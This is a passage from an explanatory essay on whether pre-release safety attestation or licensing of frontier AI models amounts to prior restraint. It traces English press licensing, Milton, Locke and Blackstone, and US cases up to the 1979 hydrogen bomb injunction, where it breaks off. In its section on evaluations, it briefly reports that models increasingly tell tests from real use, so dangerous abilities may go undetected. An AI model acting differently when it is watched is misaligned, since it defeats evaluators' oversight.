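# Safety attestation before AI release and the objection of prior restraint

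## What safety attestation and prior restraint mean

In most of the rules they have drafted for *frontier models*, lawmakers have had to consider whether developers should have to show that a model is safe before building or releasing it, or whether the state should act only on evidence of harm. Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some laws and proposals would require developers to certify safety, or get official permission, before training or releasing one. Critics compare this to the licensing of books and newspapers, and object that it burdens speech and innovation before anyone has shown a harm.

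The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may impose rules that fail or do damage, and one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. Governments have usually waited. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They doubt that society could recover in the same way from an accident with an AI system more intelligent than people. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, proposes a compulsory review in which independent evaluators would answer one question before each launch: "Is this model safe to release?"

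Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's own power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

### Two terms that are not opposites

A *safety attestation* is a formal statement by a developer, or by an evaluator it hires, that a model meets a specified safety standard. A company might sign one because a law requires it, a customer wants it, or the company hopes to prevent a stricter law.

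*Prior restraint*, a term from American free-speech law, is a government rule or order that forbids expression before it takes place. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) explains that it covers both advance bans on certain communications and requirements to get the government's permission before speaking. An ordinary penalty lets people speak first and contest the charge later, whereas a prior restraint keeps the speech from its audience until an official or a judge has decided. Courts presume that such restraints are invalid, largely because of the English system of press licensing. John Milton attacked that system in 1644, and William Blackstone, in a passage First Amendment Watch quotes, condemned it for making one man "the arbitrary and infallible judge" of every controversy.

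Freedom Forum's *Prior Restraint* lists exceptions to the presumption, including speech that could cause irreversible harm, where later punishment would protect no one. Licensing is also not always censorship. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court accepts the licensing of businesses and professions for purposes such as health and safety. A restaurant needs a permit, for example, and this is not usually considered censorship. Much of the AI dispute is about whether releasing a model is more like printing a pamphlet or opening a restaurant.

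Attestation and prior restraint can each exist without the other. A law can require a developer to file an attestation but leave it free to release the model the same day. Prior restraint can also occur without attestation, as when a judge, at the government's request, stops a newspaper from printing a secret. A law combines the two when it makes the attestation a condition of release and gives someone other than the developer the power to reject it.

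An attestation requirement that gives the government no power to block a release can still raise a different free-speech question, because the First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that forbid it. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts review compelled commercial disclosures less strictly if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A list of the tests a company ran probably fits that description, but it is less clear that a statement that the model is safe does.

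### From a published plan to a ban

The instruments that governments use or have considered differ mainly in what a release has to wait for.

| Instrument | What happens | What a release waits for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety plan | The developer publishes how it tests models and handles risks | Publication, at most |
| Signed self-attestation | The developer certifies that it has met the standard | The developer's own signature |
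| Outside verification | An independent auditor checks the plan or the model | Nothing, or the auditor's approval, depending on the law |
| Notice with a waiting period | The developer informs an agency, which may run tests | The end of the period |
| Licence | The developer applies for permission | The agency's consent |
| Ban by court order | The government persuades a judge to forbid the release | A court's consent, once the order exists |
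| Ban by official order | An official forbids the release without going to a judge first | The official's consent, or a court's reversal |

American states have so far stayed near the mild end. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. But a published framework can still be poor. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's SB 53 sets no minimum for what a company promises. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant,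 and it could drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework.

Self-attestation adds a signed statement that can be held against the company later, though the company still judges its own compliance. In July 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed rules under which a company would publish its safety framework, confirm before each frontier release that it had put the framework into practice, and certify its compliance.

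Outside verification takes at least part of that judgement away from the developer. Illinois's SB 315, as the state House passed it in May 2026, requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audit covers the company's framework, so no particular model has to wait for it. The Center for American Entrepreneurship objects in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) that the infrastructure for credible audits of this kind does not yet exist in Illinois or anywhere else. If that is right, an audit requirement could become a formality or a bottleneck, depending on whether the law lets companies release models without an audit.

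A waiting period gives the government time to examine a model before release but no power to block it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for one. Developers would have to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, for evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

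The instruments that resemble prior restraint are those that stop a release until someone other than the developer consents. They are licensing, either kind of ban, and outside verification if the law makes the auditor's approval a condition of release. If the agency does nothing, a model stays off the market under a licensing law but can be released where the state has only a power to ban. Mark and Scher analyse a full licensing system. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators in September 2026 wanted a power to block unsafe models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would confine such a power to serious cases and require a fair, clearly defined procedure for using it.

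A scheme's official name does not settle where it belongs in the table. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's framework for frontier models a "de facto" licensing system, although the administration had not published the framework. American law leaves some room for this kind of argument. The Supreme Court has recognised that a scheme that in practice makes people seek an agency's advisory opinion before they speak can raise the same concerns as a formal restraint.

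### Hardware, training and release

A requirement can also apply at different stages. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gave an early account of this in *Lawfare*, an American publication on law and national security. A developer first gains access to a large cluster of specialised chips. It then trains the model, which gains its abilities by processing enormous amounts of data, and finally deploys it. Smith, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that a licence could govern any of these stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A legislature could instead require one licence at the outset, or a release licence that depends on how securely the developer had trained the model.

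He did not want to regulate release alone because a rival state could steal a model from a cluster with weak security during training, before any release rule applies. Release rules also don't cover internal use, since a company can use a model for its own research without offering it to the public.

Before training, however, there is no model to test, so a developer can attest only to its plans, its security and its guesses about what the model will be able to do. The free-speech objection also changes with the stage. Mark and Scher consider hardware to be entirely outside the First Amendment, whereas a ban on releasing a finished model looks much more like a ban on publishing.

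### Weights, open release and evaluations

*Model weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds to its input. Each one is the strength of a connection in the model's network, and a large model can have trillions of them. People cannot read them like a program, but a computer with the right software can run them. Most leading American developers keep their weights private, run the models on their own servers and sell access through an interface. This lets them watch for misuse, change a model's safeguards or switch the model off.

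A developer gives up those powers when it releases an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues credit such models with large benefits for research and for people with few resources. They also stress that nobody can recall the weights after release, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that people can run the models where no one monitors them. This is the best argument for a check before release, because ordering the developer to withdraw the model afterwards would not remove the copies. A national rule is also weakest against open-weight models, because developers abroad can release them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight Kimi K3. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptical observers rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026. That fits the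 estimate in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the best closed models are roughly six months ahead of the best open-weight model. A licence that bound only American developers would not have stopped Kimi K3, though it might have gained a few months.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards work. Evaluators might check whether a model can find flaws in software, or try to trick it into giving dangerous instructions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation group METR, found that the company policies it compared provide for evaluations during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting work. An attestation is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict real-world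 usefulness or risk. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice. Finding such an ability is strong evidence that the model has it, but finding none is weaker evidence of safety, because the evaluators may not have tried hard enough. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards.

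### How an American court would test a rule

US courts usually apply one of two tests to laws that restrict speech. *Strict scrutiny*, the harder test to pass, requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest, such as national security, by the least restrictive means. It generally applies to laws that single out speech for its subject or message, and the government rarely passes it. *Intermediate scrutiny* requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a law that doesn't burden speech much more than necessary. It typically applies when the restriction doesn't depend on the message, as with a limit on the volume of concerts in a park.

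Mark and Scher expect a licensing law for AI to contain rules of both types. A requirement to guard the weights against theft has nothing to do with what a model might write. A test for whether the model gives instructions for a bioweapon depends on the text itself, so a court might well apply strict scrutiny. They think a carefully written law would survive either way if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, similar to the *Freedman* safeguards the Supreme Court set for film censorship in 1965.

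That may be optimistic. Under either test, the government has to show that the harm is real and "not merely conjectural", in the words the Congressional Research Service quotes. The evidence dilemma makes this harder to prove, because a government that acts earlier has less evidence to show the judge.

The prior restraint objection assumes that a model is speech, which lawyers dispute. An essay in *Lawfare* argues that language models are "pure speech" and that laws restricting them should face strict scrutiny. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in *Lawfare*, questions whether a model's outputs are communications from one human to another. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, leaves the question open but advises legislators to build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

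### Two errors and four questions

Any rule about release can fail by letting a dangerous model out or by holding a safe one back. With a given set of tests, a regulator can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, though better tests could reduce both. If it demands stronger proof of safety, it will stop more dangerous models but also delay more harmless ones and whatever good they would have done. Drug regulators have long tried to calculate this balance. A bad process can make both errors more common. Third Way, which wants compulsory review, warns that politicised decisions might let more dangerous models reach the market.

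How a scheme handles these errors depends more on four details than on its name. The details apply to both a printer's licence in 1640 and a model release in 2026.

- **Who decides?** It may be the developer, an auditor the developer pays, an agency, a minister or a judge.
- **On what evidence?** This includes who has to prove the case, since "prove it is safe" and "prove it is dangerous" can give opposite results for the same model.
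- **How fast?** A deadline matters most for what follows when the decider misses it.
- **With what appeal?** A developer may win in court and still lose, if the model has to stay off the market until the ruling and competitors have overtaken it by then.

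## Licensing of printers in England, 1538 to 1695

For most of the period from 1538 to 1695, nobody in England could lawfully print a book without permission. Many of the complaints that ended this system were about prices and trade.

Henry VIII broke with Rome in the 1530s and then tried to control what his subjects read about religion. *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538* (Deazley, 2008) describes the rules he proclaimed in November of that year. To publish any part of the Bible in English, a printer needed the approval of the king, a bishop or a member of the Privy Council, the king's body of advisers. Printers had to submit any other book in English to the Council. The Council was far too busy to review these books properly, and illicit books kept appearing. But the proclamation set a precedent for licensing all books, which governments followed for the next 150 years.

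In 1557 Mary I granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders. Only its members, or people with a special royal grant, could then print anything for sale. A member had to get the Company's permission to print a title and enter it in its register, which gave him the sole right to print it. This ownership right was an early form of copyright and the Company's main concern. It was separate from the state's licence, which dealt mainly with what a book contained.

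Historians disagree about whether Mary meant the Company to be a censor. The charter's preamble condemns seditious and heretical books, and some historians read it literally, arguing that the printers got a monopoly and policed the press in return. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, sides with those who see the charter as a fairly ordinary grant to a trade. Elizabeth I, a Protestant, confirmed it almost word for word, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine, which suggests that nobody treated the preamble as an instruction. The register also supports this view, since only about fifty of its roughly 1,600 entries between 1557 and 1571 record an official licence. The share rose to 42 per cent in the 1580s, but for a generation after the charter most books probably went to press without any official having read them.

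Charles I's government tried to close the gaps with a decree on printing, issued on 11 July 1637 by the Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury. The Archbishop of Canterbury, the Bishop of London and the chief judges had advised on the draft, according to *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, on British History Online. *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (Deazley 2008) explains that the decree applied to secular as well as religious works. Four years later Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, and state control of the press collapsed.

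Parliament soon wanted that control for itself. *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (Mendle, 2009) describes how the two Houses rebuilt the old partnership with the Stationers, who worked hard to show the new regime that they were useful. The resulting Licensing Order of 14 June 1643 required approval from licensers whom Parliament appointed. In the preamble (*An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, British History Online), Parliament complained of "false forged, scandalous, seditious, libellous, and unlicensed Papers" and admitted that earlier orders had had little or no effect.

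### One manuscript under the Act of 1662

When the monarchy returned in 1660, Parliament's wartime orders lost their force because no king had assented to them. The Licensing of the Press Act 1662 largely restored the scheme of 1637, this time as a statute. The procedure below comes from the Act's text, which is on British History Online under the title *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*.

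A London bookseller who bought the manuscript of a history of the Civil War first had to work out which official should read it.

| Subject of the book | Who could license it |
| --- | --- |
| Common law | The Lord Chancellor or one of the chief judges |
| English history and affairs of state | A Secretary of State |
| Heraldry and titles of honour | The Earl Marshal or, if there was none, the senior heralds |
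| Everything else, including religion, medicine, philosophy and science | The Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London |

Any of these officials could appoint someone else to do the reading. The heads of Oxford and Cambridge could also license books for printing there, though not on law or politics. The history would go to a Secretary of State and a medical textbook to a bishop.

The bookseller gave the licenser the whole manuscript, including the title, preface, dedication and tables. For a book in English, the licenser could demand two copies and keep one to check that nobody altered the text afterwards. If he approved, he certified in writing that the book contained nothing contrary to the Christian faith, the doctrine of the Church of England, the state, or "good life or good manners". The printer had to put this certificate at the front of the book with the licenser's name. The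 licenser had therefore vouched in public for any book he passed, including one that later caused trouble, which gave him a reason to refuse anything doubtful.

The bookseller also had to enter the title in the Stationers' register and find a lawful printer. The Act aimed to let the number of master printers fall, by death or otherwise, to twenty, besides the king's printers and those of the universities. The archbishop and the Bishop of London chose the replacements. Each printer allowed to run a press gave a bond of £300, with guarantors, that he would print only licensed books. Most could keep no more than two presses. (Plague and the Great Fire of London did much of the reducing, but London still had 35 master printers in 1668.)

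The Master and Wardens of the Company, or royal messengers with a warrant from the king or a Secretary of State, could enter a printing house with a constable whenever they thought fit and ask to see the licence. If the printer had none, they could seize the printed sheets and take him before a magistrate, who had to jail him until his trial. A first conviction barred him from the trade for three years, and a second barred him for life. The judges could add fines, prison or corporal punishment short of "Life or Limb".

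The Act set no deadline for the licenser's decision, so he could stop a book by never making one. It also set no limit on his fee, did not require him to give reasons for a refusal, and provided no appeal.

### The case for licensing

Charles II's new government thought that pamphlets had helped cause the civil war and the execution of his father, Charles I. While the licensing bill was in committee, the king told the Commons through a Secretary of State that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a great cause of the rebellion. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) notes that the government could already ban particular works and prosecute people for treason. It had no way to stop a pamphlet before people read it. The timing gave the king's claim some support, since press control collapsed in 1641 and war began in 1642, but the quarrel between Charles I and Parliament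 led to both.

Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, made the fullest case for regulation in *Considerations and Proposals in Order to the Regulation of the Press* (1663), which collected passages from treasonous pamphlets as evidence that it was necessary. The Act relied on a company of printers and booksellers to find forbidden books, but he argued that they would never search seriously because they made money from those books. He wanted officials to search instead. He also thought that there were too many printers for the lawful work available, and that those without enough of it had to "play the knaves in corners" or go hungry. On this view, limiting the number of printers was a security measure, because a printer with a comfortable living would not risk it for a seditious pamphlet.

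L'Estrange wanted to punish everyone who handled an illegal book, not just the printer, including binders, hawkers, carriers and sailors. He also wanted to pay informers. For lesser offenders he suggested marks of shame, such as wearing one blue stocking and one red.

The tract won him the post of Surveyor of the Press in August 1663, with the power to license many kinds of book himself. He also received a monopoly on printed news, and in his first issue he wrote that a newspaper made "the Multitude too Familiar with the Actions and Counsels of their Superiours". His aim was much broader than preventing rebellion, as critics of licensing usually suspect. But his point about the Stationers was sound, and their own conduct later helped to end the Act.

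*Reasons for Reviving and Continuing the Act for the Regulation of Printing*, a later anonymous paper, argues that the press needs "both Encouragement and Restraint", that England had licensed books for almost a century, and that before the Act printers had ignored repeated orders from the king and the courts. An Anglican writer under William III argued that ordinary people who met a clever heresy in print could not refute it and would give up true beliefs because they could not defend them. He trusted the clergy to tell truth from error at first sight. But a royalist had told Charles II during the Act's first two years that it had fallen "very short of the End".

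### Milton's *Areopagitica*

The most famous attack on licensing came twenty years earlier, against Parliament's Order of 1643. The poet John Milton had published a pamphlet in favour of divorce without a licence, and in 1644 the Stationers complained about him to Parliament. That November he published *Areopagitica*, also unlicensed, with his name on it but not the printer's. *Areopagitica* (1644) attacks only the Order's clause on licensing and leaves alone the clauses that protected ownership of copies. Milton begins by tracing licensing to the Inquisition, an origin he knew would embarrass a Protestant Parliament, and then turns to its effects.

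Milton doubts that anyone is fit to license books, because a licenser would need to be infallible and incorruptible. Learned men will not want to spend their days reading bad manuscripts against the clock, so he expects the post to go to men who are ignorant, overbearing, careless or after money. In Italy he had met Galileo, who was confined because his astronomy differed from that of the Church's licensers.

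Milton's best-known argument is that truth needs opposition. People who have never heard the case against their beliefs hold them only out of habit, and he says that a man who believes something only because his pastor says so may be "a heretic in the truth." Likewise, someone who has never faced temptation has not shown virtue. Milton was confident that truth would win, and in the passage that First Amendment Watch reprints in *History Speaks*, he asks "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" The Anglican writer's worry about unlearned readers is a direct answer to this, and Milton offers no evidence against it. His weaker claim, that people who never hear an objection do not fully understand their own view, holds even if truth sometimes loses.

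Milton also argues that licensing harms serious authors. An author often thinks of improvements while the book is at the press, perhaps a dozen times in one book. The printer may not depart from the licensed copy, so the author must find the same licenser again for each change, and the licenser may be out or busy. The author then either holds up the press or publishes a worse book than he could have written. Milton finds licensing insulting too, because a scholar who has spent years on a subject must appear in print like a child with his guardian, beside an official's promise that he is neither a fool nor a corrupter. He thinks this would discourage people from learning anything. He compares licensing to a trade restriction, writing that the state should not "mark and license" knowledge "like our broad-cloth and our woolpacks", lines that the Online Library of Liberty quotes in *John Milton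 on the tyranny of government licensed printing*.

Finally, he argues that the Order could not work. A royalist newspaper was circulating in London every week despite it. Foreign books came in, old ones were already on the shelves, and bad ideas could spread without any books. To protect morals by licensing, Parliament would have to license songs, dances and conversation too. He compares the scheme to shutting a park gate to keep crows in. Licensing could be both useless and crushing because it burdened the honest authors who obeyed it and failed to stop the seditious printers who ignored it.

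Parliament kept the Order. Milton also supported a narrower freedom of the press than he is usually credited with. He wanted the state to keep a "vigilant eye" on books and punish harmful ones after publication, and he approved of an earlier order that required a name on each book so that someone could answer for it. If a book without a name proved libellous, he recommended "the fire and the executioner". He would not tolerate Catholic writing at all, because he believed Catholics would destroy other religions and the civil government if they could.

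In 1651 and 1652, Milton worked as a licenser. As a secretary to the republican government, he approved issues of its newspaper, *Mercurius Politicus*. This looks like hypocrisy, though he may have been a lenient censor. When Parliament investigated a catechism that denied the Trinity, a Dutch diplomat reported that Milton admitted approving it and explained that he had once written a tract against forbidding books.

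### Why Parliament let the Act lapse

The Act of 1662 was meant to last two years. Parliament renewed it several times, let it lapse from 1679 to 1685, and revived it under James II. By the 1690s each renewal brought more complaints, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

The philosopher John Locke was among the critics. In 1693 he urged his friend Edward Clarke, a member of the Commons, to think of people who bought books as well as those who sold them. In 1694 he wrote a clause-by-clause memorandum on the Act. Free Speech History's *1695* quotes a passage on principle, in which Locke saw no reason why a man "should not have liberty to print whatever he would speak", so long as he answers for it under the law. Locke thought that gagging people for fear of what they might say was like chaining them for fear that they might hit someone.

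Most of the memorandum is about the book trade. Deazley shows that Locke was angriest at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", which held exclusive rights to the Latin classics and sold bad editions at high prices. He thought it absurd that anyone could own the works of authors who died before printing existed, and suggested limiting such rights to perhaps 50 or 70 years. He also objected to house searches. The historian Mark Goldie has corrected some scholars' earlier belief that Locke would have accepted a new Act with some censorship before printing.

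In January 1695 a Commons committee recommended renewing the Act along with other expiring laws. The House struck it from the list on 11 February without a formal vote. The Lords put it back, and on 17 April Clarke presented the Commons' reasons for refusing. *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*, on British History Online, lists eighteen reasons, very few of which concern the right to speak.

Many of the objections to the Licensing Act were about monopoly. The Stationers' Company could use its register to hold up "all innocent and useful Books", or to claim other people's work as its own. Scholars had to pay the Company's "extravagant Price" for faulty classics because the Act kept out better foreign editions. The Act also stopped trained printers from practising their trade, even harmlessly.

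Other reasons concerned cost and delay. The Act did not fix the licenser's fee, and this had allowed "great Oppression". Imported books had to stay at the London customs house until a member of the Company and a scholar chosen by the bishops came to inspect them, and the Act set no deadline for the inspection. Meanwhile, the importer might be ruined or his books might get wet and rot. A customs officer could lose his job for opening a packet of books without the inspectors present, though he could not know it held books until he opened it.

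The Commons also found the Act vague. It banned "offensive" books without defining them, and if the Catholic James II had kept his throne, officials would no doubt have called books against Catholicism offensive. (A stray "not" in the Journal reverses the meaning of this point.) The Commons thought the searches too broad and the punishments excessive. Perhaps the most damaging reason, listed first, was that the Act had failed at its stated purpose and the ordinary law could already punish seditious writers.

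The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired in May. Deazley concludes that the Commons' arguments had little to do with free speech, and he quotes the historian J.P. Kenyon, who saw no "abstract love of freedom" in the decision. That is true of most of the Commons' objections, but the Commons also saw that a licenser with no deadline and no definition of what he may forbid would be dangerous even if he had no connection with a monopoly. Kazan, in a thesis on the controversy, adds that the arguments against licensing had barely changed over the years. Parliament's attitude to royal grants of exclusive trading privileges had changed, however, so it was now willing to listen to old complaints.

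### Blackstone's definition

After licensing ended in 1695, the government tried several times in the next few years to revive it. In 1704 Daniel Defoe was still warning, in *An Essay on the Regulation of the Press*, that licensing would put learning under "the Arbitrary Power of Mercenary Men". Meanwhile, ministers relied on prosecutions for seditious libel, a crime that covered almost any written criticism of the monarch or government. Penalties could include heavy fines and indefinite imprisonment, according to an essay for the archive publisher Gale.

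In the fourth volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769), the jurist William Blackstone based his definition of the liberty of the press on this arrangement, writing that it consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications". Under this definition, anyone may publish any opinion, but is liable to punishment afterwards for publishing something "improper, mischievous, or illegal".

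Under the libel law of Blackstone's day, a jury usually decided only whether the defendant had published the words and what they referred to, while the judge decided whether they were criminal. Because truth was no defence, a printer could go to prison for an accurate report about a minister, and the press would still count as free by Blackstone's definition. American courts later gave speakers much more protection against punishment, but in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court still began from Blackstone's rule against prior restraint.

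## When American courts allow restraint before publication

American courts inherited Blackstone's rule against prior restraint but never treated it as absolute. The Supreme Court has let officials review films before cinemas show them, but it refused to let the Nixon administration stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, and that case is the best evidence on whether such orders work.

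### *Near v. Minnesota* and its exceptions

A 1925 Minnesota law let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The county attorney in Minneapolis used it against *The Saturday Press*, which had alleged that a Jewish gangster controlled gambling and bootlegging in the city and that the police were doing little about it. State courts permanently barred its publishers from putting out another such newspaper, and a judge could jail them for contempt if they did.

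The Supreme Court threw out the order in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) by five votes to four, according to Oregon State University's *Press Freedoms*. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes saw the order as censorship, because a publisher who must satisfy a judge before printing again is much like one who needs a licence. According to Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*, he also argued that the country needed a free press more than it had at its founding, because government had grown so much. Officials the paper had defamed could still sue for libel.

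Justice Pierce Butler, for the four dissenters, argued that the order was not a previous restraint in Blackstone's sense, because nobody had to approve the paper before it appeared and the judge acted only after the publishers had abused their freedom. That is a fair account of what Blackstone meant, but the order also covered issues that nobody had yet written.

Hughes accepted that the protection had limits. In wartime, he wrote, a government could surely stop people from obstructing recruitment or publishing the sailing dates of troopships and the location of troops. He also allowed restraint of obscene publications and of incitements to violence or to the overthrow of the government. None of this was at issue in *Near*, but judges in later national security cases have started from the troopship example. It is unusually clear because an enemy could use a sailing date to attack at once,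 and punishing the newspaper afterwards would not bring back the soldiers.

### Film censors and the *Freedman* safeguards

Maryland made it a crime to show a film, other than a newsreel, without a licence from its Board of Censors. The board approved films that were "moral and proper" and rejected those it thought obscene or likely to corrupt morals or incite crime. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, decided to test the law by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the board. Middle Tennessee State University's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes it as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution of 1916. The state convicted Freedman, although it admitted that the board would have licensed the film.

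In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned Freedman's conviction and let him challenge the whole licensing system even though he had never applied for a licence. The Court objected to Maryland's procedure but left in place its ruling from four years earlier, which had upheld a bare requirement to submit films in advance. Maryland's board had no deadline, and after a rejection the exhibitor had to ask for a second viewing, then appeal to a city court and finally to the state's highest court. He could not show the film in the meantime. In the only reported case with dates, the first court ruling took four months and the final one six. The state's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, so the delays had been keeping lawful films off the screen.

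Justice William Brennan thought that a board would tend to err in this direction because "the censor's business is to censor". He also saw that few people would fight it. An exhibitor had too little at stake in one film to pay for a long lawsuit, and the distributor could show it in most other states without any trouble. A censor's first decision could therefore be final in practice, whatever appeals the law offered. Brennan set three conditions for a valid system, which lawyers call the *Freedman* safeguards:

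- The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the court rules can only preserve the existing position, for the shortest workable time.
- The court must decide promptly.

He cited as a model a New York law on obscene books, under which a judge held a hearing within a day of the parties' joining issue and ruled within two days of the hearing's end. He accepted that films might need a different timetable because distributors schedule them well ahead, but he worried that an exhibitor might win only after the best time to show the film had passed. A developer whose rivals release new models every few months has the same worry.

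The Supreme Court enforced the time limits in 1968, when it rejected a Chicago ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days for administrative review before a case went to court. Maryland rewrote its law to include the safeguards, though one Supreme Court justice objected that the cost and delay of fighting the board would still deter people. Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black had wanted *Freedman* to end film censorship altogether, however quick the procedure.

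### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing material from a classified 47-volume history of how the United States made its decisions on Vietnam. Its staff had studied the documents in secret for about three months. The government asked for an injunction, a court order forbidding further publication, against the *Times* and then against the *Washington Post*. The cases reached the Supreme Court within two weeks, and the justices received the written arguments less than two hours before the hearing. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three.

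The Court's joint opinion, only a few paragraphs long, repeats that any prior restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and finds that the government had not overcome that presumption. All nine justices also wrote separately, and the six in the majority disagreed about whether the government could ever win such a case.

In the Pentagon Papers case, Justices Black and Douglas thought that the government could not block publication. Brennan would have required proof, even for a temporary order, that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like endangering a troopship already at sea. He dismissed the government's warnings of what "could" or "might" happen as conjecture.

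Justice Potter Stewart wrote the test that people now quote most often. He was convinced that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that publishing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. The test is very demanding, since "surely" excludes a mere risk and "direct" seems to exclude harm that depends on a long series of choices by other people. If an AI model might help a terrorist make a pathogen, the damage could well be irreparable, but it would be neither sure nor direct, because the terrorist would still have to get the materials, do the laboratory work and succeed.

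Justice Byron White also voted for the newspapers, although he was confident that publication would do substantial damage. He stressed that Congress had not authorised injunctions of this kind and that the government could still prosecute the newspapers afterwards. Justice Thurgood Marshall noted that Congress had refused in 1917 to let the president ban such publications and had rejected another secrecy proposal in 1957. He thought the courts should not give the government a power that Congress had withheld.

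These two opinions make the case a weaker precedent against AI licensing than its fame suggests. Congress would presumably pass a statute to create an AI licence or a power to block models. White, Marshall and, to some extent, Stewart relied on the absence of a statute, and the three dissenters would have deferred to the executive even without one.

Brennan wrote in a footnote that *Freedman* allowed short restraints on films because obscenity has no constitutional protection, whereas the Vietnam history plainly did. If other judges accept that distinction, an AI licensing law could copy the *Freedman* safeguards and still fail, unless the material it blocked belonged to an unprotected class of speech. Mark and Scher hope that quick decisions and access to a court would save such a law, but that depends partly on whether judges accept Brennan's distinction.

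The dissenters, Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justices John Harlan and Harry Blackmun, complained mostly about haste. Burger wrote that no judge in any of the courts knew all the facts, and that lawyers on both sides, who had been working around the clock, could not answer basic questions about the documents. Harlan thought judges should check only that the dispute concerned foreign relations and that the responsible cabinet secretary had personally considered the danger, and should then accept the secretary's view.

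Harlan's approach would leave very little of the presumption against prior restraint, but the complaint about haste is partly justified. A quick ruling protects the publisher but leaves the judge little time to understand difficult evidence. This would be a bigger problem in a case about a new AI model than in one about a history of a war.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later the government brought a case that relied on a statute and alleged a much worse harm. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer who had never held a security clearance. He had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and he wanted to show that official secrecy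 prevented a proper debate about nuclear weapons. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

The Act forbids anyone to disclose data on nuclear weapons with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it provides for injunctions. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction, meant to last until a full trial, on 26 March. As far as he knew, no American court had stopped a publication in this way before.

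In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin relied on sworn written statements, including one from the physicist Hans Bethe, who said that the public literature did not contain the design Morland described. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since making a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid some failed approaches and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, at a time when only five countries had one.

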